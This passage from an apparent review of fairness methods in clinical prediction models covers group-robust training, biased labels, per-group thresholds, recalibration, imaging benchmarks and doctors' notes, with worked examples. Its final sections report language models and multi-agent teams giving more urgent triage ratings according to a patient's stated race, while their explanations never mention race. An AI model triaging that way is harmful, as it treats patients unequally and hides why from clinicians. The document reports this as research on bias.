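The share of missed cases became much more equal in all three comparisons. False positive rates became more equal by sex and age but less equal by race. The model trained to be fair by race also ranked Black patients less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.740 instead of 0.785, while AUROC rose slightly for Hispanic patients and those in the "other" category.

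The more equal share of missed cases may not mean much, because a model that flagged nobody would miss every case in every group and have a spread of 0. The researchers flagged patients with a predicted risk above 7.5%, a threshold that guidelines had set for ten-year risk. But they followed patients for only 2.9 years on average, and only 1.4% had an event, so few patients would have reached the threshold.

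### Training for the group served worst

Worst-group training is meant to avoid levelling down. It looks for the model f whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

minimise over f: the largest, over all groups a, of the average loss in group a

Distributionally robust optimisation does this by changing how much each group counts. In each round, it multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η controls how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the model using the weighted loss. Suppose η is 1 and two groups start with equal weights and losses of 0.10 and 0.30. After one round, their weights become 45% and 55%. If the losses stayed the same, the weights would reach 12% and 88% after ten rounds.

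A model's loss on a group depends partly on how common the outcome is, so a high loss doesn't always mean that the model serves the group badly. Among the Stanford patients, 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. A model that gave every patient the average risk for their age group would have a loss of 0.17 in the older group and 0.04 in the younger one. Worst-group training would therefore focus on the older patients even if no model could predict their deaths better.

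*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested five versions of the method, including one that subtracts the part of the loss due to the base rate. It also tested simpler alternatives: a separate model for each group, balanced sampling (which draws equally many patients from each group at every training step), and standard training that kept the finished model with the best performance on its worst group. The five tasks were predicting death, a long stay and readmission for 212,140 Stanford patients, and predicting death in two intensive-care databases with 21,139 and 30,680 patients.

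With few exceptions, standard training on everyone's data did best overall and for each group. No method improved on it for predicting readmission. Most of the exceptions were improvements in the calibration of the model that predicted deaths at Stanford. Balanced sampling roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients, from 0.65 to 0.30 percentage points, and worst-group training did the same for patients aged 75 or over. Separate models were better calibrated for patients under 45. But worst-group training by age group also made predictions worse, especially for younger patients.

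The study could easily have missed a modest improvement from these methods, because only about 40 of the Black patients in the Stanford test data died and the 95% interval for their AUROC ran from 0.77 to 0.87. Pfohl and colleagues say the methods might help more with simpler models, smaller datasets or more extreme imbalance. Still, they conclude that a hospital wanting better predictions for a particular group will probably need data from more patients in that group or more informative features. This agrees with the analysis of error by Chen and colleagues.

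### When a constraint makes a model more accurate

If the labels are correct and there is plenty of data, a fairness constraint cannot make a model more accurate. Standard training can also produce any model that satisfies the constraint, and would do so if that model had the lowest loss. With limited data, a constraint may occasionally improve accuracy as a side effect, by preventing the model from fitting chance patterns.

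When training labels are wrong, a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proved that, under certain conditions, training on biased labels with an equal opportunity constraint produces the rule that is most accurate for the true labels.

Suppose a disease affects two groups of 1,000 people in the same way. In each group, 160 of the 200 people with a warning sign are ill, as are 40 of the 800 people without it. Doctors record every case in the first group but only a random half of the cases in the second. The recorded risk for people with the sign is therefore 80% in the first group and 40% in the second. A model makes the fewest errors on these records if it flags people whose recorded risk is above 50%, so standard training produces a model that flags only the people with the sign in the first group.

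That rule finds 80% of the recorded cases in the first group and none in the second, which violates equal opportunity. Flagging everyone with the sign finds 80% in both groups (160 of 200 recorded cases in the first and 80 of 100 in the second). These sensitivities are correct despite the wrong labels, because the recorded cases are a random sample of all cases.

| Training | People flagged | Errors against the records | Errors against true illness |
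|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Those with the sign in the first group | 180 | 280 |
| Equal opportunity | Those with the sign in both groups | 220 | 160 |

Judged by the records, the constraint adds 40 errors. In fact, it prevents 120.

Blum and Stangl found that equalized odds and demographic parity do not work under such broad conditions. In the example, flagging everyone with the sign gives a recorded false positive rate of 5% in the first group and 13% in the second, because undiagnosed patients count as healthy. The correct rule would therefore violate equalized odds. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) examines a case where equalized odds can work, in which the missing cases are absent from the data altogether. That could happen if ill people never reached the hospital, but a patient with a missed diagnosis usually stays in the data, recorded as healthy.

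The theorem depends on three main conditions that a clinic would struggle to check. One is that the well-recorded group is large enough and its labels are not too noisy. If the second group in the example were more than three times the size of the first, the constrained model with the fewest recorded errors would flag nobody.

Another condition is that doctors miss cases at random. If they more often miss patients without the warning sign, the sensitivities calculated from the records are wrong, and equalising them will not equalise the true ones. In practice, the misses are far from random, as blood samples from UK Biobank showed for diabetes.

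The remaining condition is that the true base rates are equal. Suppose instead that doctors record every case in both groups, and that the disease is half as common in the second group, both among patients with the sign and among those without it. The hospital's records would be the same as before, but 40% would be the true risk, and the constraint would raise the number of true errors from 180 to 220. We would therefore need information from outside the records to tell whether the constraint helps or harms.

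Even when all the conditions hold, the benefit depends on the threshold. A doctor who acts at a risk of 30% would treat everyone with the sign in both groups even without a fairness constraint, since the recorded risks are 80% and 40%. The theorem also covers only which patients are flagged, so the 40% risk estimate, which a doctor might want to discuss with the patient, remains too low.

Under this theory, the Stanford experiments could not have detected a fairness constraint that compensated for missed diagnoses, because they trained and tested models on the same kind of recorded outcome. This hardly weakens their negative results for deaths in hospital and length of stay, which hospitals record almost completely. It matters more for heart attacks and strokes identified from diagnosis codes, and for readmissions, because Stanford's records may not include readmissions to other hospitals.

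### Setting a different threshold for each group

Developers can also adjust the threshold at which a finished model flags patients in each group, without retraining the model. They calculate each group's error rates at every threshold, on patients whose data was not used to train it, and choose the thresholds that make the rates equal across groups. This takes little computation, and a hospital can do it with a model bought from a company.

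Sometimes no fixed thresholds give equal rates, so the software chooses at random between two thresholds. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found that the widely used Fairlearn software gave different results in otherwise identical runs unless the random seed was fixed. In a clinic, two patients from the same group with the same score could get different advice by chance.

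Suppose a treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 10%, and a hospital lowers the threshold to 7% for one group to equalise sensitivity. Treating 1,000 patients in that group with an 8% risk would lower net benefit by the equivalent of 22 correct treatments. But if doctors had recorded only half of the group's cases, the true risk would be 16%, and treating the same patients would raise net benefit by the equivalent of 67 correct treatments. Whether the lower threshold helps patients therefore depends on how accurate the labels are, and the same is true of a fairness constraint applied during training.

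A different reason to use separate thresholds is that a treatment can affect groups differently. In Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues' formula for subgroup net benefit, each group can have its own treatment effect and threshold. If a drug causes more side effects in older people, for example, a higher threshold for them is better for their health, whatever it does to error rates.

In simulations, group thresholds reliably narrow the gaps in error rates between groups. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested them on synthetic patient data for 16 prediction tasks, such as diabetes, sepsis and stroke, where the true labels were known. They measured the larger of the between-group gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate. Group thresholds narrowed it in all 48 runs, by 28.5 percentage points on average, but the study did not measure benefit to patients.

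Results on real data vary more. In eight evaluations, Narla used Fairlearn's thresholds to try to equalise flagging rates between groups, with data from seven independent sources in fields such as criminal justice, lending and education. The gap in flagging rates narrowed in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 percentage points, but widened in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5. Most of the large gaps that failed to narrow involved tiny groups, one of which had a single member in the test data. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, 13 of the 14 large gaps narrowed.

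The only health dataset came from a survey of 15,830 Americans, and the models predicted who would use a lot of medical care. At first, the share of people flagged differed between racial groups by 7 to 9 percentage points. Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced the gap to about 1 point for logistic regression and gradient boosting, but increased it from 9 to 25 points for a random forest. The random forest had almost memorised its training data, and Narla had used the same data to choose the thresholds. With thresholds chosen on separate data, its gap fell from 9 to 4 points.

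Accuracy in the health models fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Part of that drop is unrelated to fairness, because the software also gave equal weight to the groups with and without the outcome, while the original models did not. This weighting can also greatly increase the number of flags. In the lending data, one model predicted default for under 4% of borrowers before the adjustment and about 40% in every income group after it, twice the true rate. A hospital whose flagging rates became equal in this way might not have enough staff to respond.

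The survey's label is use of care, which, like cost, is a poor proxy for need when some people have trouble getting care. Equal flagging rates might partly compensate for this, but without a separate measure of illness, nobody can tell whether the additional flags go to people who need help.

### Recalibrating each group

Recalibration corrects predicted risks instead of making error rates equal. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers a and b for each group on patients the model has not seen:

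new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

If a group's risks are all too low, setting a above 0 raises them. If they are too extreme, a value of b between 0 and 1 pulls them closer together. As long as b is positive, patients within the group stay in the same order, so the group's AUROC does not change. If the labels are accurate and the group is large enough to estimate a and b well, one group's predictions can improve without making another's worse.

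Patients belong to several groups at once, and a model can be calibrated for women and for Asian patients but not for Asian women. Multicalibration deals with this by checking calibration in many overlapping groups. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* explains the algorithm, which first sorts predictions into ranges, such as 10% to 20%. Suppose Asian women in that range have an average prediction of 15%, but 19% of them have the outcome. The algorithm raises their predictions by 4 percentage points. This moves some predictions into another range and changes the averages for women and for Asian patients, so the algorithm rechecks every group and repeats the process until no gap exceeds a chosen limit.

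The emergency-admissions study set the limit at 1 percentage point and ignored any combination of group and range with less than 0.1% of the patients. Without a minimum size, the algorithm would adjust predictions to match chance variation. For example, among 20 patients with a true risk of 15%, the observed rate will often be 5% or 25%.

The best-known test of this approach in medicine is a 2021 study by Noam Barda and colleagues, summarised in *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*. They used records from Clalit, a large Israeli health organisation, to recalibrate two established scores, the Pooled Cohort Equations (1,021,041 patients) and FRAX, which predicts bone fractures (1,116,324 patients). They grouped patients by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Among the 30% of patients kept for testing, the adjusted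 scores were much better calibrated across these groups than the originals.

The method succeeded on a scale that few other fairness methods have matched, and it improves the number a doctor uses to make a decision. But every group had at least 5,000 members, so the study doesn't show that the method works for small groups. The test patients also came from the same health organisation as the other patients in the study, and the labels came from that organisation's records.

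Recalibration does not reliably equalise error rates, which is unsurprising given the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. In simulations by Roy and colleagues, recalibrating each group produced better risk estimates than changing the thresholds did, but it narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19 of 48 runs.

*Against reflexive recalibration* raises a more serious objection, which is that some researchers adjust a model without asking why it was miscalibrated. For example, the Framingham heart score overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers replaced the score's average risk factors and event rate with those of the new population, but did not discuss what had caused the overestimates.

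Whether recalibration helps depends on why a group's recorded rate of heart disease is low. If the group really has less heart disease, lowering its predicted risks spares people needless treatment. But the recorded rate may also be low because doctors miss cases, or because many patients already take statins. In the example with the warning sign, 20% of each group were ill, but only 10% of the second group were recorded as ill. A model that correctly predicted an average risk of 20% for the second group would look badly miscalibrated, and recalibration would reduce its average prediction to 10%.

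### Two readmission models from 2026

Newer studies sometimes report better results than the Stanford ones. Two of them used the public dataset of American hospital stays by people with diabetes, with recorded readmission within 30 days as the label.

The racial weights used by Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An made flagging rates more equal but sensitivity less equal. The researchers had chosen two main measures in advance, AUROC and the gap in flagging rates. An earlier version of their paper claimed that both accuracy and fairness improved, but they withdrew the claim when they rebuilt the analysis from the raw data and AUROC got slightly worse. They also tried using the new model only for the 1% of test records with the most missing data or unusually many past visits, and the old model for the rest, but the gap in flagging rates barely changed.

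The weighted model was poorly calibrated. Its calibration slopes ranged from 1.48 to 3.90 across racial groups. The ideal slope is 1, and a higher slope means the predictions are too close together. The overall Brier score had improved, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the problem.

Lu and Xu report a much larger improvement from their synthetic patients and their method for learning shared patterns. The gap in flagging rates fell from between 20 and 23 percentage points to between 7 and 8, depending on which race they trained on. Compared with their own model without the two additions, the AUROC gain was between 0 and 0.06. This is a fairer comparison than the one they made with five existing methods, which had AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.51 on this task, no better than guessing and often worse.

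In some of the tests, the gap may have narrowed mainly because the model flagged far fewer people. When Lu and Xu trained on Hispanic patients and tested on White patients, accuracy rose from 43% to 84%, while AUROC hardly changed (0.583 and 0.589). About 11% of patients were readmitted, so missed readmissions can make up at most 11 percentage points of the error rate, and false alarms must have fallen from at least 46% of patients to at most 16%. When a model flags few people in any group, the groups' flagging rates tend to move closer together. Raising the original model's threshold might have had much the same effect.

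Fewer flags cannot explain every result. When Lu and Xu trained on Black patients, accuracy rose much less, by 1 to 4 percentage points, but the gap still fell from 21 to 7 points. The study did not measure calibration or net benefit, so it is unknown whether the more equal flags would lead to better decisions. Readmission is also an ambiguous label, because a patient who needs to return to hospital but can't get there counts as a success.

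### From predictions to treatment

A developer who wants to help patients could judge fairness methods by their net benefit in each group, but few do. In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) examined 74 papers from across machine learning that measured an additional property such as fairness or robustness. Of these, 62 tried to improve the property, and 48 checked how this affected other measures. Only one recommended concretely how to use such measurements to build a better system overall.

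Another study by Pfohl and colleagues, published in 2022, examined models that estimate ten-year heart risk to guide statin treatment. Adding fairness terms to training typically gave no group of patients a higher net benefit than standard training followed by a carefully chosen treatment threshold. The threshold should reflect how well the drug works, what patients prefer and how well the model is calibrated. The researchers advise developers to aim for calibrated models that predict well for every group.

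The result makes sense because net benefit at a given threshold depends only on which patients are above it and which are below. An accurate, calibrated model already puts most patients on the correct side, and a fairness term can equalise error rates only by moving some of them across. But the researchers limit their conclusion to outcomes that are measured equally well in every group. If doctors overlook heart attacks more often in women, for example, a model can have a high net benefit when calculated from the records while leaving many women at high risk untreated.

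In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) tried training a model directly for net benefit, without any fairness term. Net benefit changes only when a patient's predicted risk crosses the threshold, so small changes to a model usually have no effect on it and give ordinary training methods no direction for improving the model. The researchers therefore replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth curve that became steeper as training went on.

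The new method did not consistently improve net benefit in a heart study of 3,781 people, 630 of whom developed coronary heart disease within 15 years. Across 44 other datasets, it may have slightly improved logistic regression, but it did not improve more flexible models. This fits the Stanford results, in which it was hard to improve on standard training by changing the objective while using the same data.

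All of these studies compared predictions with past records or simulated patients, and none changed anyone's treatment. A higher net benefit is therefore only an estimate of what would happen if doctors followed the model and the treatment worked as expected. The transplant rate among Black kidney patients rose after American hospitals credited them with lost waiting time, but that policy corrected a formula and a waiting list and did not add a fairness term to a model's training.

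## Do fairness methods work better on medical images and clinical text?

The studies in the previous section mostly used tables of codes, test results and visits. Medical images and doctors' notes contain far more detail, which might help fairness methods work better. On images, some methods have improved results for the group that a model served worst, but in large comparisons most do no better than carefully tuned standard training. Much of the research on clinical text instead tests whether a language model's advice changes when the patient's stated race or sex is the only thing changed.

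### Missed disease on chest X-rays

In 2021 Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that neural networks trained on large public collections of chest X-rays missed disease more often in underserved patients. They counted a patient as underdiagnosed if the label showed a disease but the network predicted "no finding". Underdiagnosis was more common in women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and those on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It was more common still in some people in more than one of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

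Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker replied in 2022 that biased data could produce the same pattern. The original researchers had split the images at random into training and test sets, so the test labels would have any faults that the training labels had. Software had extracted those labels from radiologists' reports, perhaps with more mistakes for some groups than others. The groups also differed in age and in how common each disease was.

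Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill, and a network detects 180 of the ill patients in each group. In the second group, the software has also labelled 40 healthy patients as ill. If the network correctly calls those 40 healthy, they count as misses, so its measured miss rate is 10% in the first group (20 of 200) and 25% in the second (60 of 240), although it misses 20 ill patients in both.

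*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of bias in such data. A disease may look different in two groups, for instance because doctors refer one group for scans at a later stage. It may be more common in one group for reasons that will not hold elsewhere, such as poor access to care. The labelling may also differ, for instance because software that labels images from their reports is more accurate in one language than another. The same images and labels can fit several of these explanations, and each may need a different remedy.

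The reply shows only that the test could not separate a biased network from biased labels, so the X-ray networks may still have been unfair. Comparing models with doctors helps somewhat. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that, across five datasets, general-purpose X-ray models underdiagnosed marginalised groups more than board-certified radiologists did, especially groups such as Black women. Wrong labels are a less likely explanation for this gap, since they would usually count against the radiologists too.

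### Equality by making everyone worse

Fairness training can respond to a gap like this by levelling down. Suppose each of two groups has 100 ill patients.

| Model | Found in first group | Found in second group | Gap | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Levelled down | 65 | 65 | 0 | 70 |
| Improved for the second group | 90 | 80 | 10 | 30 |

A developer who looked only at the gap would choose the second model, which misses 30 more ill patients than the model with standard training, including 5 more in the group it was supposed to help.

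Image networks are prone to levelling down because they can almost memorise their training images. If a network classifies every training image correctly, its sensitivity is 100% in each group, so there is no gap for a fairness penalty to correct during training, and the gap appears only on new images. *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2026) explains that developers therefore have to hold back some images to measure and correct the gap, but that training on fewer images makes the network worse, particularly for small groups.

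Two studies from 2022 found levelling down in practice. Dominik Zietlow and colleagues found that most fairness methods, when tested on photographs of faces, narrowed gaps by making predictions worse for every group, and most of all for the group with the best results. Haoran Zhang and colleagues found that methods that equalised results between groups on chest X-rays also made them worse for every group, and that methods aimed at the worst-served group did no better than balancing the training data.

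*MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark by Yongshuo Zong and colleagues, extended the comparison to eleven training methods and several kinds of medical image. The fairness methods did not significantly improve on standard training, and how the developer chose among the finished models often mattered more than the training method.

A weak baseline can make a new method look good, so *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) used more than 10,000 hours of processor time to tune standard training and about a dozen alternatives. Most fairness methods did not reliably produce models that were better for both groups than the best standard one. The most dependable improvement came from RandAugment, which randomly rotates, recolours or otherwise alters the training images and has no fairness term.

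Only two of their seven datasets are medical. HAM10000 contains about 10,000 images of skin lesions, which they grouped by patient age. Fitzpatrick17k contains photographs of skin, which they grouped by skin tone. The table gives the AUROC for detecting malignant lesions, both overall and for the group where it was lower.

| Training method | HAM10000, overall | HAM10000, worse group | Fitzpatrick17k, overall | Fitzpatrick17k, worse group |
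|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.884 | 0.847 | 0.897 | 0.884 |
| RandAugment | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.913 | 0.902 |
| Bias Mimicking | 0.895 | 0.865 | 0.910 | 0.899 |
| Worst-group training | 0.877 | 0.840 | 0.907 | 0.901 |
| Demographic parity penalty (MCDP) | 0.830 | 0.803 | 0.917 | 0.905 |

In both datasets, the penalty made the groups' flagging rates almost identical. It levelled down badly on HAM10000 but gave the best results of these five methods on Fitzpatrick17k, so a developer could not have predicted its effect on one set of skin images from the other. RandAugment did not help the worse-served age group in HAM10000. Bias Mimicking, which resamples the images so that ill and healthy patients have a similar mix of groups, improved all four figures. This is encouraging, but with so many methods and only two medical datasets, one method could easily do well by chance.

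Tan and colleagues also tested large vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image: LLaVA-1.6 (2024), Qwen2.5-VL (2025), Gemma 3 (2025), Llama 3.2 (2024) and Llama 4 Scout (2025). Larger versions were usually more accurate but not consistently fairer. These tests used pictures of people and birds, so they are only indirect evidence about medicine.

On the skin images, the researchers tested two older models, CLIP (2021) and BLIP-2 (2023), without further training. CLIP had an AUROC of 0.52 on HAM10000, barely better than guessing. Its gap between age groups was 0.041, the same as with standard training. A debiased version reduced the gap to 0.022 but was no better at diagnosis.

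### Moving to another hospital

A method that narrows a gap at one hospital may not do so at another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined six collections of chest X-rays from around the world, as well as skin and eye images. When tested on new patients from the same source as the training data, fairness training produced models that were accurate and performed about equally well across groups. But the models that were fairest on these patients were often not the fairest on data from elsewhere. Models whose internal features contained less demographic information tended to remain fairer in new places.

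This could happen, for example, if two errors cancel out at the first hospital. Suppose the hospital's portable X-ray machine makes disease harder to see, and staff use it more often for older patients. Fairness training might compensate by raising older patients' scores. At a hospital that uses the same machine for everyone, the model would still raise older patients' scores, even though there would be no difference in machines to compensate for.

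Moving a model to new data can also spoil its calibration. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) tested unchanged versions of the three best models from a 2020 melanoma competition, including the winner, ADAE, on 603 images from a New York cancer centre. The models had calibration problems on the new data, often overestimating risk. The images included too few patients with darker skin to evaluate the models on them, so the study could not show whether calibration is worse for those patients.

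Even new software at the same hospital may change the gaps in error rates between patient groups. Many scanners now use AI to turn a noisy, low-dose image into a clear one before anyone reads it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) passed chest X-rays through three such programs and then through a diagnostic network. Average accuracy hardly changed, but the gap in error rates between men and women widened significantly in 8 of 36 comparisons and never narrowed significantly. The gap between age groups widened in 4 and narrowed in 8.

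Most of these shifts were small compared with the diagnostic network's existing gaps, though a few reached about 5 percentage points. Retraining the reconstruction programs with either balanced sampling or a penalty for unequal error rates did little to reduce the shifts.

### Whether the image reveals the group

The harm from biased labels depends on whether a network can identify which group a patient belongs to. Jones and Glocker call this subgroup separability and measure it by training a second network to predict the group from the image. The AUROC was 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina, 0.72 for sex in skin images, 0.89 for skin type, 0.94 to 0.95 for race in chest X-rays and at least 0.98 for sex in chest X-rays.

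For each of eleven combinations of dataset and patient attribute, researchers randomly relabelled 25% of one group's ill patients as healthy in the training data. They trained ten disease models on these labels and ten on the original labels, then tested all of them on the original labels. Where the AUROC for recognising the group from the images was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group tended to fall further as the group became easier to recognise.

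This happens because a network that cannot distinguish the groups has to learn one rule for both. Suppose a certain shadow appears equally often in images from two groups, and 60% of the patients with it are ill in each group. After the relabelling, the recorded rate is still 60% in the first group but 45% in the second. A network that cannot distinguish the groups predicts 52.5% for everyone with the shadow, so at a 50% threshold it flags them all. If the network can distinguish them, it predicts 60% for the first group and 45% for the second, and it misses every ill patient with the shadow in the second group.

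Sharing one rule spreads the error between the groups without removing it. With a threshold of 55%, the first network would flag no patients with the shadow, even those in the first group, whose labels were correct. Small datasets may also partly explain why there was no significant loss at low separability. The retinal photographs came from PAPILA, which has only 488 images, so a moderate loss of accuracy would be hard to detect.

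The same reasoning helps explain the mixed record of methods that train a network to discard information about the group. Jones and Glocker prove that if future data resemble the training data in every respect, including the wrong labels, such a method loses accuracy whenever it removes information that standard training would have used. Any group information that standard training uses must help predict the recorded label, so discarding it makes those predictions worse. Benchmarks that split one biased dataset at random will therefore make these methods look useless.

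Jones and Glocker introduced a bias into the training data and tested the methods on unbiased data. Where the images clearly revealed who belonged to the disadvantaged group, the methods raised accuracy for that group and left the other group's about the same. Where the images revealed little about group membership, the methods made predictions substantially worse for both groups. Developers can use this result because they can measure how clearly their images reveal group membership before training, but they can't use it to find out whether their own labels are biased.

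Biased labels can also make groups easier to tell apart. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, studied networks that outline objects such as skin lesions or tumours. When one group's training outlines were systematically too tight or too loose, the network's internal features separated the groups more clearly. The researchers propose letting the network learn each group's style of outlining and then applying the better style to everyone. This requires knowing which group has the better outlines.

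### Helping one group without harming another

Several recent methods are designed to avoid levelling down. Rystrøm and colleagues set a minimum sensitivity for every group, so making a model worse for the group it serves best does not help to meet the target. They train 21 small classifiers on top of one shared network, each with a different part of the data held back. They then use the held-back images to adjust that classifier until it finds, say, 70% of the ill patients in each group. Every image therefore helps to train most of the classifiers and to adjust one of the others. The final answer is a majority vote.

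A majority vote can detect more of a group's cancers than the individual classifiers only if they each detect more than half, so the minimum detection rate has to be above 50%. If three classifiers make independent errors and each detects 70% of the cancers, the majority detects 78%, but if each detects 40%, the majority detects only 35%. In practice, classifiers trained on overlapping images make many of the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller.

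The researchers measured the best accuracy each method could reach at a given minimum sensitivity, averaged over minimums from 50% to 100%. On Fitzpatrick17k, where the smallest group had only 60 positive images, their method scored 67.7%, compared with 57.0% for an ordinary ensemble and 51.3% for standard training. On HAM10000, the improvement over an ordinary ensemble was small, from 69.8% to 71.1%. All of these accuracies are below the roughly 86% that a model would get by flagging nobody, because finding most of the cancers in every group causes many false alarms.

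In August 2026, Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) presented the CMAC-MMD training framework as proof that medical AI can close diagnostic gaps without losing accuracy. The framework comes from *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (Zhang, Dunn and colleagues, 2025), which *npj Digital Medicine* later published. CMAC-MMD builds on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. For each training image, the method calculates a margin, which is how much more closely the image matches the correct description than the best-matching wrong one. It penalises differences between groups in the whole distribution of these margins, so that the model's confidence in the right answer is about equal across groups. It needs patients' group labels only during training.

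The main test used HAM10000, with six groups defined by age and sex. The researchers counted the cancers each model missed in the test images.

| Group | Cancers | Missed with standard training | Missed with CMAC-MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women up to 40 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Women 41–60 | 55 | 6 | 3 |
| Women over 60 | 67 | 12 | 9 |
| Men up to 40 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Men 41–60 | 66 | 10 | 9 |
| Men over 60 | 170 | 28 | 21 |
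| Total | 379 | 64 | 46 |

No group had more missed cancers than before, and the overall AUROC rose from 0.94 to 0.97, so this is not levelling down. The evidence that the gap between groups shrank is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest difference in sensitivity between groups fell from 50 to 26 percentage points, but the counts in the table imply a fall from 28 to 20. The younger men had 8 cancers, so one missed case changes that group's sensitivity by 12.5 points. The reported test statistic of 16.1 matches a calculation that treats each gap as a proportion of all 1,990 test images, which greatly overstates the certainty of the result.

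Older methods also came close. Giving more weight to images from scarce groups, for example, produced the same AUROC of 0.97 and a gap of 28 points. On photographs of the retina, CMAC-MMD reduced the sensitivity gap for glaucoma from 41 to 31 points, while the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.72, a difference that could be due to chance. FairCLIP, an earlier fairness method for the same kind of model, widened the gap to 66 points when the researchers applied it to age, sex and race in turn. CMAC-MMD therefore looks like a modest improvement on reweighting, and large gaps remain.

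Reweighting also did well in *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025), outperforming an explicit fairness penalty when groups were severely imbalanced. *FairMed-VLM* reports larger gains. Across six imaging benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 73.1% to 78.3%, and the demographic parity gap, which measures how much flagging rates differ between groups, fell from 14.2% to 6.2%. However, equal flagging rates are a doubtful goal in medicine.

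### Doctors' notes

In a patient's record, sentences belong to a note, notes belong to a hospital visit, and visits follow one another over the years. In *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, researchers report that in their 2026 study, models that preserved this structure predicted better and treated racial groups more equally than models that read the record as one long text. Some of the models that ignored it drifted towards predicting the most common outcome for everyone.

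That drift would look fair by many criteria. The better result came from a more suitable design, which fits Elzayn and Goldin's view that accuracy and fairness go together. The result is weaker evidence for fairness training itself.

### Changing one word in the description

Language models can also give advice directly, and researchers test them by changing only the patient's stated identity. In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. Each case had 32 versions, which differed only in details such as race, income, housing or gender identity, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*. The models tended to recommend more urgent or more invasive care for marginalised patients.

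Hospitals may soon use several language models together, on the theory that the models will correct one another's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested this theory in October 2026 with 120 real cases from an emergency department. They wrote each case as a short description and changed "a 47-year-old male", for example, to "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male". They tested Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, both released in December 2024, and Mistral Small 3.1, Qwen3-32B and MedGemma 27B, all from 2025.

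Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies rated the patient's urgency on a five-level scale, read some or all of the other copies' answers, revised their own twice, and passed them to a final step that made the decision. The experiment tested five models with four patterns of communication and ran each combination three times, for 60 runs in total. On average, the teams rated the Black versions as more urgent than the White ones in 57 runs and rated the two equally in 3. Hispanic and Asian versions also received more urgent ratings than White ones in nearly every combination.

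The differences were small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level on average. In one combination with Qwen3, the Black version got the more urgent rating in 24 of 360 pairs and the White version in 1, and the ratings were identical in the other 335. Across all combinations, the ratings differed in about 8% of roughly 7,200 pairs, with the Black version rated more urgent in 438 and the White version in 121. The models' answers vary somewhat by chance, but that should favour each version about equally. The 60 runs reused the same 120 cases, so the agreement among five models is more persuasive than the count of 57.

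Telling the final step to ignore race did not help, nor did removing race from the description it received, because the copies' ratings already reflected race. Asking every copy to guard against stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem either. In a rerun with two of the models, none of the 1,983 explanations from cases where the decisions differed by race mentioned race.

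The gap did shrink when each copy of the model was given a different version of the patient description, along with the other copies' answers. Removing race from the description at the start was simpler. It necessarily eliminates the gap, and it hardly changed accuracy. This works for a short description whose only clue to race is one word, but a full record contains many other clues, as the vital signs and X-rays did.

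### Consistent advice can still be wrong

A test like this measures whether a model gives the same answer for both versions of a patient. Suppose the patient should be at level 2, and a model puts the White version at level 3 and the Black version at level 2. The model fails the test, although its answer for the Black version is correct. If it put both versions at level 3, it would pass, even though either answer would make the patient wait too long.

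This is a real possibility in the emergency cases. Wang and colleagues compared the models' ratings with the hospital's for 60 of them. A single copy got the same rating as the hospital gave only 35% to 44% of the time, depending on the model, and the models tended to rate patients as less urgent. The ratings for Black versions were therefore slightly closer to the hospital's in four of the five models. Wang and colleagues argue that the disparity is still harmful, because emergency departments have limited staff and the order of treatment should not depend on a racial label. That is a good reason to want consistent ratings, but it does not show which patients were rated wrongly.

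Different answers for men and women are sometimes appropriate. For example, a doctor should consider pregnancy in a woman with abdominal pain but not in a man. Wang and colleagues therefore tested for sex bias using only cases where sex should make no difference.

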